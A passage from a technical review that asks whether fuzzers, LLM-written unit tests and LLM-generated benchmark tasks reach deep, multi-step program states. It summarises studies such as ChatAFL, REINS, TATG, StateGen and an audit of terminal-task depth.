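| Branches of code | +5.8% | −2.1% |

In the repeat study, most of the gain in transitions remained, but the gain in states nearly disappeared and the gain in code coverage became a small loss. The two studies used different versions of most of the servers, so their results are not exactly comparable. A large gain in transitions with little or no new code is also plausible, because a new transition can connect two states that the fuzzer had already reached, and the server may run only previously covered code between them.

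Both studies counted distinct response codes as states, and neither measured depth. Some of these codes indicate errors that a single bad message can cause. The RTSP specification's diagram has only four states, none more than two messages from the start. A fuzzer can therefore find more states or transitions without going deeper.

Meng and colleagues switched on the three tasks one after another to find out which mattered, but they recorded only branch coverage. The templates raised it most, by 3.04 percent, while the added messages raised it by another 0.82 points and the suggestions by another 1.95 points. The experiment doesn't show which task produced the much larger gain in transitions, although only the suggestions are directly meant to reach new states.

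The number of steps is known for one of the faults that ChatAFL found. Live555 can crash when a client sends SETUP, PLAY, PAUSE and PLAY in that order, because the server releases some memory during the pause and then uses it again. The crash requires all four messages. The specification's diagram would not reveal this fault, since it labels the server "ready" before both the first PLAY and the second. Like the labels for refunds, "ready" does not record the earlier steps that affect what happens next.

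AFLNet missed this fault, and so did NSFuzz, another fuzzer without a language model. The recorded sequences contained no PAUSE message, and neither fuzzer produced one in any run. The chain is only four steps long, so the missing message type held these fuzzers back more than the chain's length did. ChatAFL found nine previously unknown faults in total, of which AFLNet found three and NSFuzz four.

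### Newer protocol fuzzers

Wang and colleagues built a fuzzer, APFuzz, to reach what they call the deep state space. APFuzz tracks variables in the server's code that record the state of the conversation, and it uses a language model to identify the fields in binary messages. Across 13 servers, it covered 10.03 percent more branches than AFLNet.

It is hard to tell how much of this the language model contributed. NSFuzz, which also tracks state variables, gained 8.56 percent without a model. The model identified fields with 93 percent accuracy for DNS, the protocol that looks up internet addresses, but only 24 percent for SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. APFuzz gained 35.9 percent on the DNS server and lost 2.1 percent on the SSH server. These results suggest that the model helped where it was more accurate, but HNPFuzzer, which doesn't use a model, gained 34.0 percent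 on the same DNS server.

APFuzz also illustrates why the number of states a fuzzer reports is a poor measure of depth. On the file server LightFTP, AFLNet counted about 24 states and APFuzz counted four, even though APFuzz covered more of the code. The counts differ because AFLNet counted response codes, while APFuzz counted values of state variables.

A language model can also write the random generator, which then runs on its own. *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes a tool, ChatFuMe, that works this way. It uses about 6,000 tokens in an hour, compared with 217,000 for ChatAFL. One of the generators printed in the paper produces sequences for MQTT, a messaging protocol for small devices. GPT-4o-mini or a similar small model could write that generator in seconds.

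This generator mostly produces short sequences. It starts with a connection message, and after each further message it stops with a probability of one half. A sequence therefore contains at most three messages on average, and fewer than one in 500 reaches ten messages after the first. If the chance of stopping were 5 percent, up to 63 percent of sequences would reach that length. ChatFuMe uses the results to revise its generators, but it asks the model whether to add or remove message types, not whether to change the sequence length.

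A single printed program is weak evidence about language models in general, but it is a direct example of one writing a shallow test generator. The faults that ChatFuMe found are also consistent with shallow testing. Eight of the 12 are in PyModbus, a library for industrial equipment, and occur when a message is shorter than the code expects. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly exposes "surface-level bugs", but they report no figures on depth.

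### Test harnesses and structured inputs

To fuzz a library, a tester needs a *harness*, a short program that passes the fuzzer's input to the library's functions. The harness determines which functions run and in what order, so even a good fuzzer reaches only shallow states if the harness makes only one or two calls.

*Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from j40, a library that reads JPEG XL images. A useful harness makes seven calls, which load the image, set the output format, move to a frame, fetch the frame, get its pixels, read a row of them and free the memory. Harnesses from two earlier tools based on language models called only two functions each. The longest chain in the useful harness leads from the image to the frame to the pixels to the row, a path depth of 3. One of the short harnesses loads the image and moves to a frame,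 a path depth of 1. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to explain the need for their tool, SynapseFlow, so it may not be typical.

SynapseFlow first analyzes which functions pass data to one another. A language model then writes the harness in four stages, with a check after each, and returns to an earlier stage when a check fails. On 25 projects, these harnesses covered 1.7 to 4.3 times as many branches as those of three earlier tools. When Zhang and colleagues had the model write the whole harness from a single prompt, coverage fell by 46.7 percent. We would expect such a drop from the earlier arithmetic on retries, since one wrong call can make the whole harness useless.

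The comparison measured branches, but it also hints at shallow testing. Some of the earlier tools' harnesses called more functions than SynapseFlow's and still covered less code. For the library libxml2, PromeFuzz called 88 functions and covered 1,965 branches, while SynapseFlow called 76 and covered 6,316. Inspection showed that many of the earlier harnesses called functions without passing them the fuzzer's input, so they tested little of the library despite calling many of its functions.

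SynapseFlow did poorly on servers that need a long exchange of messages. On the SSH server Dropbear, it covered 118 of 8,012 branches, and switching to a stronger model added none. The obstacle there was the underlying fuzzer, which sends one input at a time and isn't designed for such exchanges.

Language models also help with inputs that have a strict format. *Concolic execution* runs a program on an input, records the condition at each branch, and uses a solver to calculate a new input that would take a different branch. *Large Language Model-Driven Concolic Execution for Highly Structured Test Input Generation* (Tu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual solver changed the word "return" to "r9turn" to satisfy one condition in a JavaScript interpreter, which rejects that spelling immediately. Between 85.3 and 99.9 percent of the solver's inputs failed at this early stage. A language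 model met the same condition with the letter "e", which kept the word intact.

With the model, more than 100 times as many inputs passed the first check, and the tool covered 14.15 percent more lines than SymCC, which it extends. Tu and colleagues describe the newly reached code as deeper, and it does lie further inside the program. But it is shallow if each input file counts as one step, because a single file is enough to reach it.

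### Agents that choose the order of threads

The agent-guided scheduler from *REINS* had only a small advantage over other schedulers on the 52 programs described earlier. It was also much slower, taking a median of seven minutes to trigger a fault, because the agent has to read code and reason about it. But it never needed more than about 100 runs of a program to trigger one, while the other schedulers sometimes needed thousands.

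A harder test used 75 larger programs, each with 20 deliberately inserted faults. With five hours per program, the schedulers found the following numbers of faults:

| Scheduler | Faults found out of 1,500 |
|---|---|
| Agent-guided (REINS) | 769 |
| SURW, which samples schedules evenly | 731 |
| Burckhardt and colleagues' scheduler, set to depth 10 | 489 |
| Random choice of threads | 439 |

Random choice found most of its faults in the first hour and hardly any after that. The agent found nothing in the first five minutes, overtook SURW after 60 to 90 minutes and was still finding faults at the end.

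The agent uses feedback from earlier runs to revise its plans. In one example, it tested whether a thread in Firefox's JavaScript engine could overwrite a flag with an outdated value and so switch off a safety check. Its first plan put two events in order, but every run ended normally because another thread corrected the flag before any code relied on it. The second plan put four events in order and required the flag to have a certain value when it was overwritten, and the engine crashed. On five variants of a video encoder, *REINS* triggered 68 faults, 23 of them with a revised plan. A general-purpose agent with the same scheduler but without this procedure triggered 46, and random choice triggered 30.

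The agent did worse than SURW on some programs, such as raytrace, where it found 36 faults and SURW found 60. Many of the faults it missed there appear only when a variable reaches a particular value, which builds up over many thread switches. The agent identified what had to happen but couldn't steer the program through all the switches, while methods that try huge numbers of schedules reached the value by chance. These cases suggest that the agent still has difficulty with faults that require a very long accumulation of small steps. The study counts faults without giving their bug depth, so it can't show exactly where the agent's advantage ends.

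The Live555 crash and the agent's revised plans suggest only that a language model inside a feedback loop can reach deeper states than a random generator. Much of that advantage comes from the loop, which runs each attempt, reports the outcome and keeps whatever made progress. A model that writes tests without running them has to get every step of a long test right the first time.

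## Unit tests written by language models

Researchers have studied AI-written unit tests by giving a model a function and examining the tests it writes, and by comparing tests that coding agents added to real projects with tests that people wrote. None of the studies below counts the steps needed to reach the tested states, so the evidence on depth has to come from what they did count, such as unusual inputs, branches, lines and mocks.

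### Inputs the models leave out

Shi and colleagues had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions. They prompted each model in four ways for each function, which gave 14,320 test files. About 72 percent of the files ran properly and received a score. For each input to a function, the researchers listed the values a careful tester would try, based mainly on the input's type, and checked which of them the tests used.

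| Value a test could try | Share of cases in which the tests tried it |
|---|---|
| False | 93.8% |
| True | 93.1% |
| Empty text or list | 38.8% |
| Null | 34.8% |
| Negative number | 23.8% |

Branch coverage can hide these gaps. If a function begins by checking whether a string is null or empty, one test with an empty string and one with an ordinary string cover both branches without trying null.

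The figures are good evidence of happy-path bias, but not of a bias toward shallow states, since null is only one step away. A happy-path bias can even lead to deeper tests. In the online order, a declined card is two steps from the start, while the state with both items refunded is six steps away, and every step on the way there succeeds. A tester who tried only things that work could therefore reach the deepest states in the graph without seeing a declined card.

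Shi and colleagues also gave two of the models 700 simpler functions, half of them no longer than three lines. Negative and empty inputs were again among the values tested least, even though these functions have almost no states that take many steps to reach.

How often a model tries null depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.4 tried it in 33 percent of cases when it wrote tests directly, 66 percent when it wrote a plan first, and 69 percent when it also saw which mutants its tests had missed. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the analysis couldn't determine the value of 29.3 percent of the inputs. Programmers' tests have long had the same bias, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models do worse, because nobody wrote tests by hand for the same functions.

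### Exception handlers

An exception handler is code that runs when something goes wrong. Shi and colleagues emptied each handler in turn and checked whether the tests detected the change. The average score was 0.100, meaning the tests detected about one change in ten. When the researchers instead removed statements that raise an exception, the score was 0.475.

A test can miss an emptied handler because it never runs the handler, or because it runs the handler without checking what it did. Only the first is a failure to reach a state, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The study also found that when the tests triggered an exception, they detected a change in its type 62.5 percent of the time. If they checked handlers equally well, a score of 0.100 would mean that they ran about 16 percent of the handlers. This is a rough guess, because handlers may be harder to check. For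 example, a handler that only writes a message to a log has few effects that a test can check.

An error handler that no test runs may still be reachable in a few steps. A test can trigger a handler for badly formatted numbers by supplying "abc" as input, but a handler for a lost database connection might need a connection that works for several calls and then fails.

The scoring may also have removed some of the deeper tests, because it left out every file that didn't run properly. Suppose a model gets each step of a test right 95 percent of the time. A two-step test then runs properly 90 percent of the time and a ten-step test only 60 percent, so the remaining tests are shallower on average than the ones the model wrote.

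### Branches in real functions

Branches can be a better measure of depth than inputs, because a program reaches some branches only after several conditions are met. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, built a benchmark called ULT from 3,909 Python functions in public code. They chose functions with many decisions and left out any whose tests they found in a large public collection of code, since a model might have memorized those tests. Twelve open models, each with at most 33 billion parameters, wrote five tests per function, one at a time, and were told to make each test different from the earlier ones. The same models also wrote tests for TestEval, an older benchmark of 210 solutions to programming puzzles.

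| Average branch coverage | One test | Five tests |
|---|---|---|
| TestEval (puzzles) | 69.8% | 82.0% |
| ULT (real functions) | 17.5% | 30.2% |

The ULT functions contain more decisions on average, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Huang and colleagues measured *cyclomatic complexity*, which for a single function is roughly the number of decisions plus one. Among functions with a complexity between 10 and 20, CodeLlama's tests covered close to 70 percent of branches in the puzzles and less than 30 percent in ULT.

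Complexity doesn't measure how deep a branch lies, however. A function with ten checks in sequence has a complexity of 11, and so does a function with ten nested checks. Every test reaches all ten sequential checks if none of them ends the function early, but a test reaches the innermost nested check only by passing the other nine.

Familiarity accounts for some of the difference. When the researchers added functions whose tests were public, average branch coverage with five tests rose from 30.2 to 40.1 percent. The limit of five tests may also matter. A puzzle solution often runs a loop over its input, so a single test can take many branches. A real function that divides its input into a dozen cases and returns a different answer for each needs a dozen tests, even if every case is equally easy to reach. The low coverage from a single ULT test fits this explanation, although the study didn't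 examine it.

ULT also leaves out most of the setup that makes a state deep. Huang and colleagues excluded functions that depend heavily on other code in the same project, so that a model could test each remaining function from its source code alone. A tester can usually call these remaining functions directly, without first taking other steps to put the system in the right state.

### When the state before the call matters

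Wang, Xu and Briand (2026) construct an example in *TATG* in which those earlier steps matter. A program reads a file one *token* at a time, such as a field name, a piece of text or a number. One of its methods returns the next value as text if it can, and the result depends on the program's current position in the file.

| Reader's current token | What comes next in the file | Result |
|---|---|---|
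| Field name | Text | The text |
| Field name | Null | Null |
| Field name | Whole number | The number as text |
| Null | Anything | Null |
| Another token, or none yet | Reading fails | Error: "Stream error" |
| Another token, or none yet | Reading succeeds | Error: "Not a text value" |

A test that creates a new reader and immediately calls the method may reach only the last row. To get a text back, the test must first move the reader to a field name. Suppose the file contains one field, "city", with the value "Oslo", inside a pair of braces. The test creates the reader, moves it to the opening brace, moves it to the name "city" and then calls the method. This takes four steps instead of two.

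In this example, the ordinary result takes more steps to reach than the error. A model that skipped the preparation would write tests that mostly trigger the error, the opposite of a happy-path bias. A study that only looks for missing error cases would therefore not detect that these tests stop after too few steps. The example is invented, so it shows how tests can miss branches that need preparation, but not how often they do.

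The tool that Wang and colleagues built, also called TATG, keeps a list of what remains to be tested:

1. It analyzes the source code and writes down a goal for each branch, such as "reach the null case after moving to a field name". Each goal includes the preparation it needs, the call to make, the kind of check to use and a condition for success. A language model then looks for goals that the analysis missed.
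2. The model writes tests for the goals, and the tool runs them.
3. The tool marks each goal as open, attempted, satisfied or blocked. The next prompt lists the goals that remain, with a note on what went wrong in the previous attempt.
4. After up to five rounds, a second stage of up to five more rounds adds goals for mutants that the tests haven't detected.

On 141 complex Java methods, TATG beat Panta, an earlier tool that shows the model which paths through the code it has not yet covered. Averaged over two models, TATG's line coverage was 22.15 percentage points higher, its branch coverage 20.14 points higher and its mutation score 37.66 points higher. It also needed less than a third as many tests. The table also includes results for Claude Code, a general coding agent that the researchers ran with the same two models.

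| Branch coverage | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Panta | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| TATG, first stage only | 51.7% | 57.7% |
| TATG, both stages | 67.7% | 71.2% |
| Claude Code | 51.6% | 68.4% |

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from tracking unmet goals, because the researchers didn't test TATG without this tracking. The first stage already tracks goals, and its branch coverage is only five or six percentage points higher than Panta's, although it uses half as many rounds. Most of the gain comes in the second stage, which also gives the model new information about undetected mutants.

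With the stronger model, Claude Code did nearly as well as TATG, and the gap in branch coverage wasn't statistically significant. It wrote three times as many tests and used more than twice as many tokens, but it had no list of goals, only error messages and overall scores after each of up to ten rounds. This suggests that a capable model can work out much of the necessary preparation by itself if it can run its tests and try again.

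Higher branch coverage doesn't prove that the tests went through the necessary steps. Under TATG's goals, a test can cover the same branch either by moving the reader through its public methods or by using a mock file that delivers the right tokens.

### Paths through a function and calls that lead to it

Other tools also tell the model how to reach a particular piece of code. *Navigating the Labyrinth* (Liao, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes JUnitGenie, which takes one path through a method at a time and gives the model only the information relevant to that path. In the paper's example, a method from a library that encodes words by their sound makes three checks in a row. Either of the first two can end the call, so a test reaches the third only with a word and a position that pass both. On 2,258 complex Java methods, JUnitGenie improved branch coverage by 29.6 percent on average over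 earlier tools.

Liao and colleagues call such code "deeper", but the whole path lies within a single call, so it is deep only if each check, rather than each call, counts as a step. JUnitGenie's tests also use a special Java feature to call private methods, which normally only their own class can call. Such a test skips the public calls that would normally lead to the method, and may run the method in a state that those calls could never produce.

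Newer models need less help with conditions inside a function. In *NEUROTESTGEN*, Zhang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate inputs that satisfy all the conditions along a path and include them in the prompt. They compared this method with Panta on 130 Java classes.

| Branch coverage | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Panta | 65.2% | 87.2% |
| With calculated inputs | 70.9% | 88.9% |

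The calculated inputs added 5.7 percentage points with the older model and only 1.7 with the newer one. Switching to the newer model added 22 points to Panta's result, but some of that gain may have little to do with paths, because the share of Panta's tests that ran successfully also rose, from 66 to 97 percent.

JUnitGenie and NeuroTestGen both ignore repetition, which is one of the main ways to reach states that take many steps. When a path contains a loop, JUnitGenie keeps only the first pass. NeuroTestGen skips the contents of loops when it calculates inputs. Neither tool would therefore target a fault that appears on the hundredth pass. High branch coverage wouldn't reveal this gap, because one or two passes can cover the same branches as a hundred.

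Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that preparation is the main obstacle. In *Call-Chain-Aware LLM-Based Test Generation for Java Projects*, they argue that finding uncovered code is easier than building the objects and making the calls needed to run it. Their tool, CAT, searches the project for chains of calls that end in the method under test, then gives the model those chains and the ways to construct each object involved. On the benchmark Defects4J, CAT covered 12.97 percentage points more branches than another tool, Panta, and 9.61 more when Panta had the same amount of time. On four projects released after the model, CAT led by 7.48 points with equal time.

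CAT isn't better everywhere. EvoSuite, a search program that doesn't use a language model, covered more branches on five of the 14 Defects4J projects.

One of the paper's examples also shows how a longer test can go wrong. The model wrote two tests for a method that decides whether some data looks like XML, a common text format. The short test calls the method directly, with a mock that delivers the characters "<", "r" and "o". The long test builds a format detector, gives it some XML and relies on the detector to call the method. But as printed in the paper, the long test sets up the detector with the parts for JSON, a different format, so the XML method never runs. The test would still pass, because it only checks that the detector returns something. A count of steps would rate the long test as deeper, although only the short one runs the method.

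### Length in real projects

*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) examines ten TypeScript projects to which agents had added many tests. Nine of the projects still contained AI-written tests in their latest release.

| | AI tests | Human tests |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in lines | 12 | 11 |
| Longest test in lines | 87 | 699 |
| Median number of checks | 2 | 1 |
| Average complexity | 1.09 | 1.31 |

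Typical AI and human tests are about equally long, and the extra line in an AI test may just be the extra check. The longest tests differ greatly between the two groups, which could mean that agents avoid the long scenarios people sometimes write, though there are at least two other explanations.

The study counted a test as human if a person had written any line of it. Long tests have more lines for someone to edit, so they are more likely to count as human even if an agent wrote almost all of them. If each line of an AI-written test had a 1 percent chance of a later human edit, a 12-line test would have an 89 percent chance of still counting as AI-written. The chance would be 42 percent for an 87-line test and less than one in 1,000 for a 699-line test. Such edits happened in the tenth project, where agents wrote all the tests added during the study period, but people had removed or changed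 every one by the latest release.

A larger sample also tends to have a larger maximum. Agents made only 16.4 percent of the commits (saved sets of changes to a project) that added tests. Suppose one test in 1,000 is longer than 87 lines, whoever writes it. A sample of 500 tests then has a 61 percent chance of containing none that long, while a sample of 5,000 would contain about five. It would be fairer to compare the share of tests above a fixed length, such as 50 lines, ideally among tests that only one author has written or edited.

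Line count is only a rough measure of steps. A 699-line test may consist mostly of sample data, and a three-line loop can make a hundred refunds. Loops seem to be rare in both groups. A complexity of 1 means a test contains no loops or conditions, so an average of 1.09 means at most 9 percent of the AI tests contain any, compared with at most 31 percent of the human ones. More of the human tests could therefore repeat steps many times, but the difference in complexity was statistically significant in only two of the nine projects.

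Yoshimoto and colleagues also measured how coverage changed with each commit that added tests. They could do this in three projects, with 59 commits by agents and 472 by people.

| Average change in branch coverage, in percentage points | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| liam | +0.074 | −0.142 |
| appkit | +0.183 | +0.008 |
| helper | +0.006 | +0.213 |

Agents' commits did better in two projects and worse in the third, and all the changes in coverage are small. The tests may not be the only cause of these changes, since a commit that adds a new feature along with its tests can lower the project's coverage. The results don't suggest that agents' tests reach less code than people's, but a test can reach a deeper state without running any new code, as in the double refund example.

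### Mocks in place of earlier steps

Agents also appear to use more mocks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26 percent of non-agent commits.

Part of the gap comes from differences between projects. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for others, which the researchers class as a small effect. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27 percent and 24 percent, a negligible effect. The "others" may include people who used an AI model without crediting it in the commit, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

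A project's instructions also affect how often agents use mocks. In Home Assistant, a smart-home program, agents are instructed to mock outside services, and 70 percent of their test commits added mocks. The share was only 14 percent in liam, a tool that draws database diagrams. A third project's instructions forbid mocks except in place of a language model, and Hora and Robbes found only five commits by agents there that added any.

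Whether a mock helps to test deep states depends on what the agent would have done without it. In the shop, a mock order history can stand in for the six steps before the second refund. If the agent would otherwise have tested only the first refund, the mock makes its tests deeper, provided it is faithful to the real shop. But if the agent would have taken the six steps anyway, the mock makes the test less reliable, because the test no longer checks that those steps lead to that history.

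Many mocks don't replace a chain of steps. In one commit that Hora and Robbes reproduce, the test replaces a random identifier with a fixed one so the result is the same every time. In another, it replaces an evaluation function and checks that the program called it exactly once. An agent's commit in liam comes closer to skipping steps, because it repeatedly uses a helper named "createMockState". The name suggests that the tests construct a state directly instead of reaching it step by step, but the study doesn't describe the steps that would normally lead to that state.

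Hora and Robbes identified mocks by searching the names in the code for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". They checked 100 of the commits they had found, and 94 did add mocks. This method can't show whether a mock replaced one value or a long history. They leave to future work whether the agents could have avoided some of their mocks.

One of their results does bear on how tests reach a state. A *fake* is a simplified but working version of a component, such as a small in-memory database. If a test needs a delivered order, a test with a fake order database has to create, pay for and ship the order first, because the database starts out empty, whereas a mock can simply return a delivered order. Agents added something named "fake" in 32 percent of the projects where they used mocks, while other authors did so in 57 percent of the same projects. But one use per project was enough to count,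 and the other authors had more opportunities. In projects with 10 to 49 commits by agents, the median number of mock-adding commits was one for agents and 12 for others.

### More varied boundary checks

*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares 179,732 test files written by agents with 24,941 written by people, all from open-source projects. In this sample, agents did not neglect unusual inputs more than people did.

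| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of boundary checks (score) | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Tests for null | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| Strong checks of the result | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| Risk of unreliable results (rate) | 0.41 | 0.30 |

These results are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues, who compared models with a complete list of cases rather than with programmers. If a model tries null in 35 of 100 cases where it could, and programmers do so in 20, the model falls far short of the complete list but still does better than the programmers. Nobody has yet compared models with programmers on the functions that Shi and colleagues used.

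Agents and people may also have tested different code. A function that reads dates has many more boundaries to check than a login button. If projects tend to give agents code like the date function, the agents' tests will look more varied even if a person would have written the same ones.

Greater variety doesn't show that agents' tests are deeper, because only some boundaries, such as a full stack, take many steps to reach.

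The higher risk of unreliable results comes mostly from tests that read and write files or depend on something that varies between runs. For example, a file left over from one test can change the outcome of the next. But these tests also show that agents don't replace everything with mocks. A test that saves an order to a real file and loads it again takes two real steps, and it can reveal a fault in saving that a mock file would hide.

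## Benchmark tasks written by language models

Some studies of benchmark tasks come closer to measuring depth than the unit-test studies do. They suggest that most tasks written by language models are shallow, and that many human-written tasks are equally shallow. A model can write much deeper tasks if it carries out each part before writing the next.

### Variety in short sequences of calls

Huang and colleagues, who measured path depth, also built StateGen, a tool that generates coding tasks in which a model must make several function calls in a row. StateGen builds a program one call at a time, using a hand-built state machine to track which calls are possible at each step. It gives priority to calls that follow up an earlier call in a new way. GPT-4.1 then describes the finished program in ordinary language, and that description becomes the task.

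The researchers compared StateGen with two simpler generators. One was the same state machine without the priority for new combinations, and the other was GPT-4.1 alone, working from the documentation. GPT-4.1 wrote 40 programs for each of three applications under the same limits as StateGen, including five calls per run. For each generator, the researchers calculated

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{distinct ordered pairs of consecutive calls}}{M^2}$$

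where $M$ is the number of different calls the application offers. With five or six calls per application, there are 25 or 36 possible pairs. GPT-4.1 covered clearly fewer of them than either version of the state machine, even though 40 programs of five calls contain 160 consecutive pairs.

This shows that GPT-4.1's programs were narrow, but not that they were shallow. Suppose a shop offers five calls: create, pay, ship, return and refund. Forty programs that make these calls in this order cover only four of the 25 possible pairs of consecutive calls, but every program reaches depth 5. Forty programs that each make the same calls in random order would almost certainly cover all 20 pairs of different calls, but the shop would reject many of the calls, and hardly any of the programs would reach a refund. Since all the generators had to make the same number of calls, the experiment couldn't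 show whether GPT-4.1 would have stopped earlier if it could choose how many to make.

### Chains in existing benchmarks

Huang and colleagues used StateGen to build a benchmark, StateEval. They generated 180 tasks, read them all, rejected 27, and sampled 120 from the rest. The table compares StateEval with four older benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Who or what wrote the tasks | Calls per task | Path depth |
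|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | People | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| DS-1000 | People, in questions on the website StackOverflow | 2.07 | 0.37 |
| BigCodeBench | GPT-4 and human programmers together | 3.68 | 0.48 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (140 tasks) | People | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| StateEval | A state machine, with descriptions by GPT-4.1 | 7.16 | 2.00 |

The four older benchmarks are shallow by this measure. Even in BigCodeBench, the average is 0.48, so at least 52 percent of the tasks contain no chain. BigCodeBench is the only one of the four that a language model helped to write, and it has the longest chains, but it also has the most calls. StateEval's chains are much longer, but they come from the state machine, so they don't show what a language model would write by itself.

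Factors other than chain length also make these tasks hard. Every run in StateEval makes five calls, but GPT-4.1 solved 78 percent of the tasks using PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and less than half that share of the tasks using a little-known service for storing user sessions. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen many more examples of PyTorch code during training.

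### Reading questions that turned out easier

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two human-written reading benchmarks. CondaQA has questions about what follows from a negated statement, and DROP has questions that require counting, comparing or calculating. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions about passages from the originals. It also wrote edits, small changes to a passage or question that test whether a model has understood it.

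The instructions originally given to human workers produced few valid CondaQA questions, so the researchers developed their own prompts over several rounds. One researcher then judged at least 100 examples of each kind.

| What GPT-4 Turbo wrote | Share valid |
|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 72.8% |
| CondaQA edits (three kinds) | 88.6% to 98.2% |
| DROP questions | 88.7% |
| DROP edits that change the order of events | 86.0% |
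| DROP edits that add a reasoning step | 65.0% |

Sixteen language researchers then compared generated and human-written examples without knowing which was which, and often preferred the generated ones. But when five models answered the valid questions, they generally did better on the generated versions.

| Average of the five models | Human version | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| CondaQA, accuracy | 74.1% | 80.9% |
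| DROP, word overlap with the right answer | 60.7% | 81.6% |
| DROP, question and its added-step edit both right | 34.4% | 53.2% |

In one of the exceptions, Llama 3.3 answered a CondaQA question correctly for all four versions of its passage in 51.2 percent of the human-written sets but only 36.4 percent of the generated ones.

The gap on DROP may also exaggerate how easy the generated questions are, because the human-written questions in the comparison were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 percent on them, but 83.1 percent on 1,000 other questions from the original benchmark. It scored 84.8 percent on the generated questions, so for this model they were about as hard as ordinary DROP questions.

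Each question is a single step whoever writes it, so the generated questions weren't shallower even where they were easier. The edits that add a reasoning step come closest to a test of depth. In a human-written example, the original question is how much more one painting sold for than another, and the edited question is how much more a painting sold for than two others combined. If each lookup and calculation counted as a call, the edit would raise the path depth from 1 to 2.

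These edits were harder for GPT-4 Turbo than any other kind. Only two of the first 16 were valid. The share of valid edits rose after the researchers listed types of reasoning in the prompt and filtered out edits that added no step or merely joined two questions. This is some evidence that the model had trouble lengthening a chain of reasoning, even when told to. But the 16 language researchers judged 78.1 percent of the generated edits valid, close to the 84.4 percent for human ones.

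### Newer question writers

Studies with models newer than GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2024, have had mixed results. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had 13 models write questions, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, and compared these with human-written questions from 12 datasets. Models scored slightly higher on a mix of questions from five of the 13 than on the human-written questions, and the two sets ranked the models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.91). The results depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4.1-mini's were so easy that every model got nearly all of them right.

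The researchers suspect that long questions are easier because they give away more detail. That can't explain why Gill and colleagues' generated CondaQA questions were easier than the human-written ones, because the generated questions were shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27.

*YourBench* (2025) reports the opposite result. Its system recreated seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and models scored lower on the new questions than on the originals. Faulty questions may explain some of the lower scores, since human reviewers judged about 15 percent of another set of the system's questions invalid.

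The most recent comparison, *CHIMERA* (2026), had AI judges rank mathematics and physics problems by overall quality. On average, the judges ranked problems by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. This makes it less likely that newer models always write easy questions, although the ranking reflects the judges' opinions, not how often models solve the problems. None of these studies measured depth.

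### Test cases for programming problems

Programming benchmarks need test cases as well as tasks, and language models now write many of the test cases too. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found that AI-written test cases catch errors typical of language models much more often than errors made by human programmers. Models' errors tend to be more alike than people's.

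The tests miss many of the models' errors too. The researchers took AI-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, which relies on generated test cases, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode. There, 20 percent of the solutions to medium problems and 40 percent of those to hard problems failed.

They also tried several ways of generating tests for 270 recent problems, with about 41 incorrect human solutions per problem. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests with every method.

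| Method, with 50 tests per problem | Incorrect solutions caught | Problems where the tests caught all of them |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes complete tests (TestChain) | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| The model generates random inputs, and a correct program supplies the answers | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| The model first studies people's correct and incorrect solutions (SAGA) | 90.6% | 32.6% |

Writing more tests of the same kind helps less and less, because similar tests miss the same errors. If one test catches a given error with probability $p$, and the average correlation between tests is $\rho$, Ma and colleagues estimate that $n$ tests catch it with probability

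$$P \approx 1 - (1-p)^{\,n/(1+(n-1)\rho)}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, 50 tests catch about 85 percent of errors and 1,000 tests catch about 89 percent, which is the limit however many tests are added. If the tests were independent, 50 would catch almost all errors.

Like the StateGen experiment, this study measures how narrow the tests are. Most of these tests give a program one input and check one output, which counts as a single step. Depth could still matter when the input is a long list of operations, or when a correct solution is too slow and fails only on a large input. A model that writes out every number in a test may produce only small inputs, while SAGA has the model write a script that can produce large ones. The study grouped slow solutions with wrong ones, so its results can't show how much this matters.

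### An audit of terminal tasks

The most direct evidence comes from a different group's paper, *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026). It examines 734 tasks that an agent attempts in a computer terminal, entering one or more commands each turn and reading the output. The researchers told the agent how many turns it had and stopped it at that limit. They tried limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns with two models and recorded the smallest limit at which either model succeeded, which can be called the task's *turn depth*.

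Turn depth counts how many times the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do next. An agent that knows how the shop works could put all seven steps of the double refund into one script, so the turn depth would be 1. If each refund required a code that the shop displays only after the return, the agent would have to stop twice to read a code, and the turn depth would be 3.

| Tasks | Written by | Solved | Solved tasks with turn depth of 3 or less | Median lines in the reference solution |
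|---|---|---|---|---|
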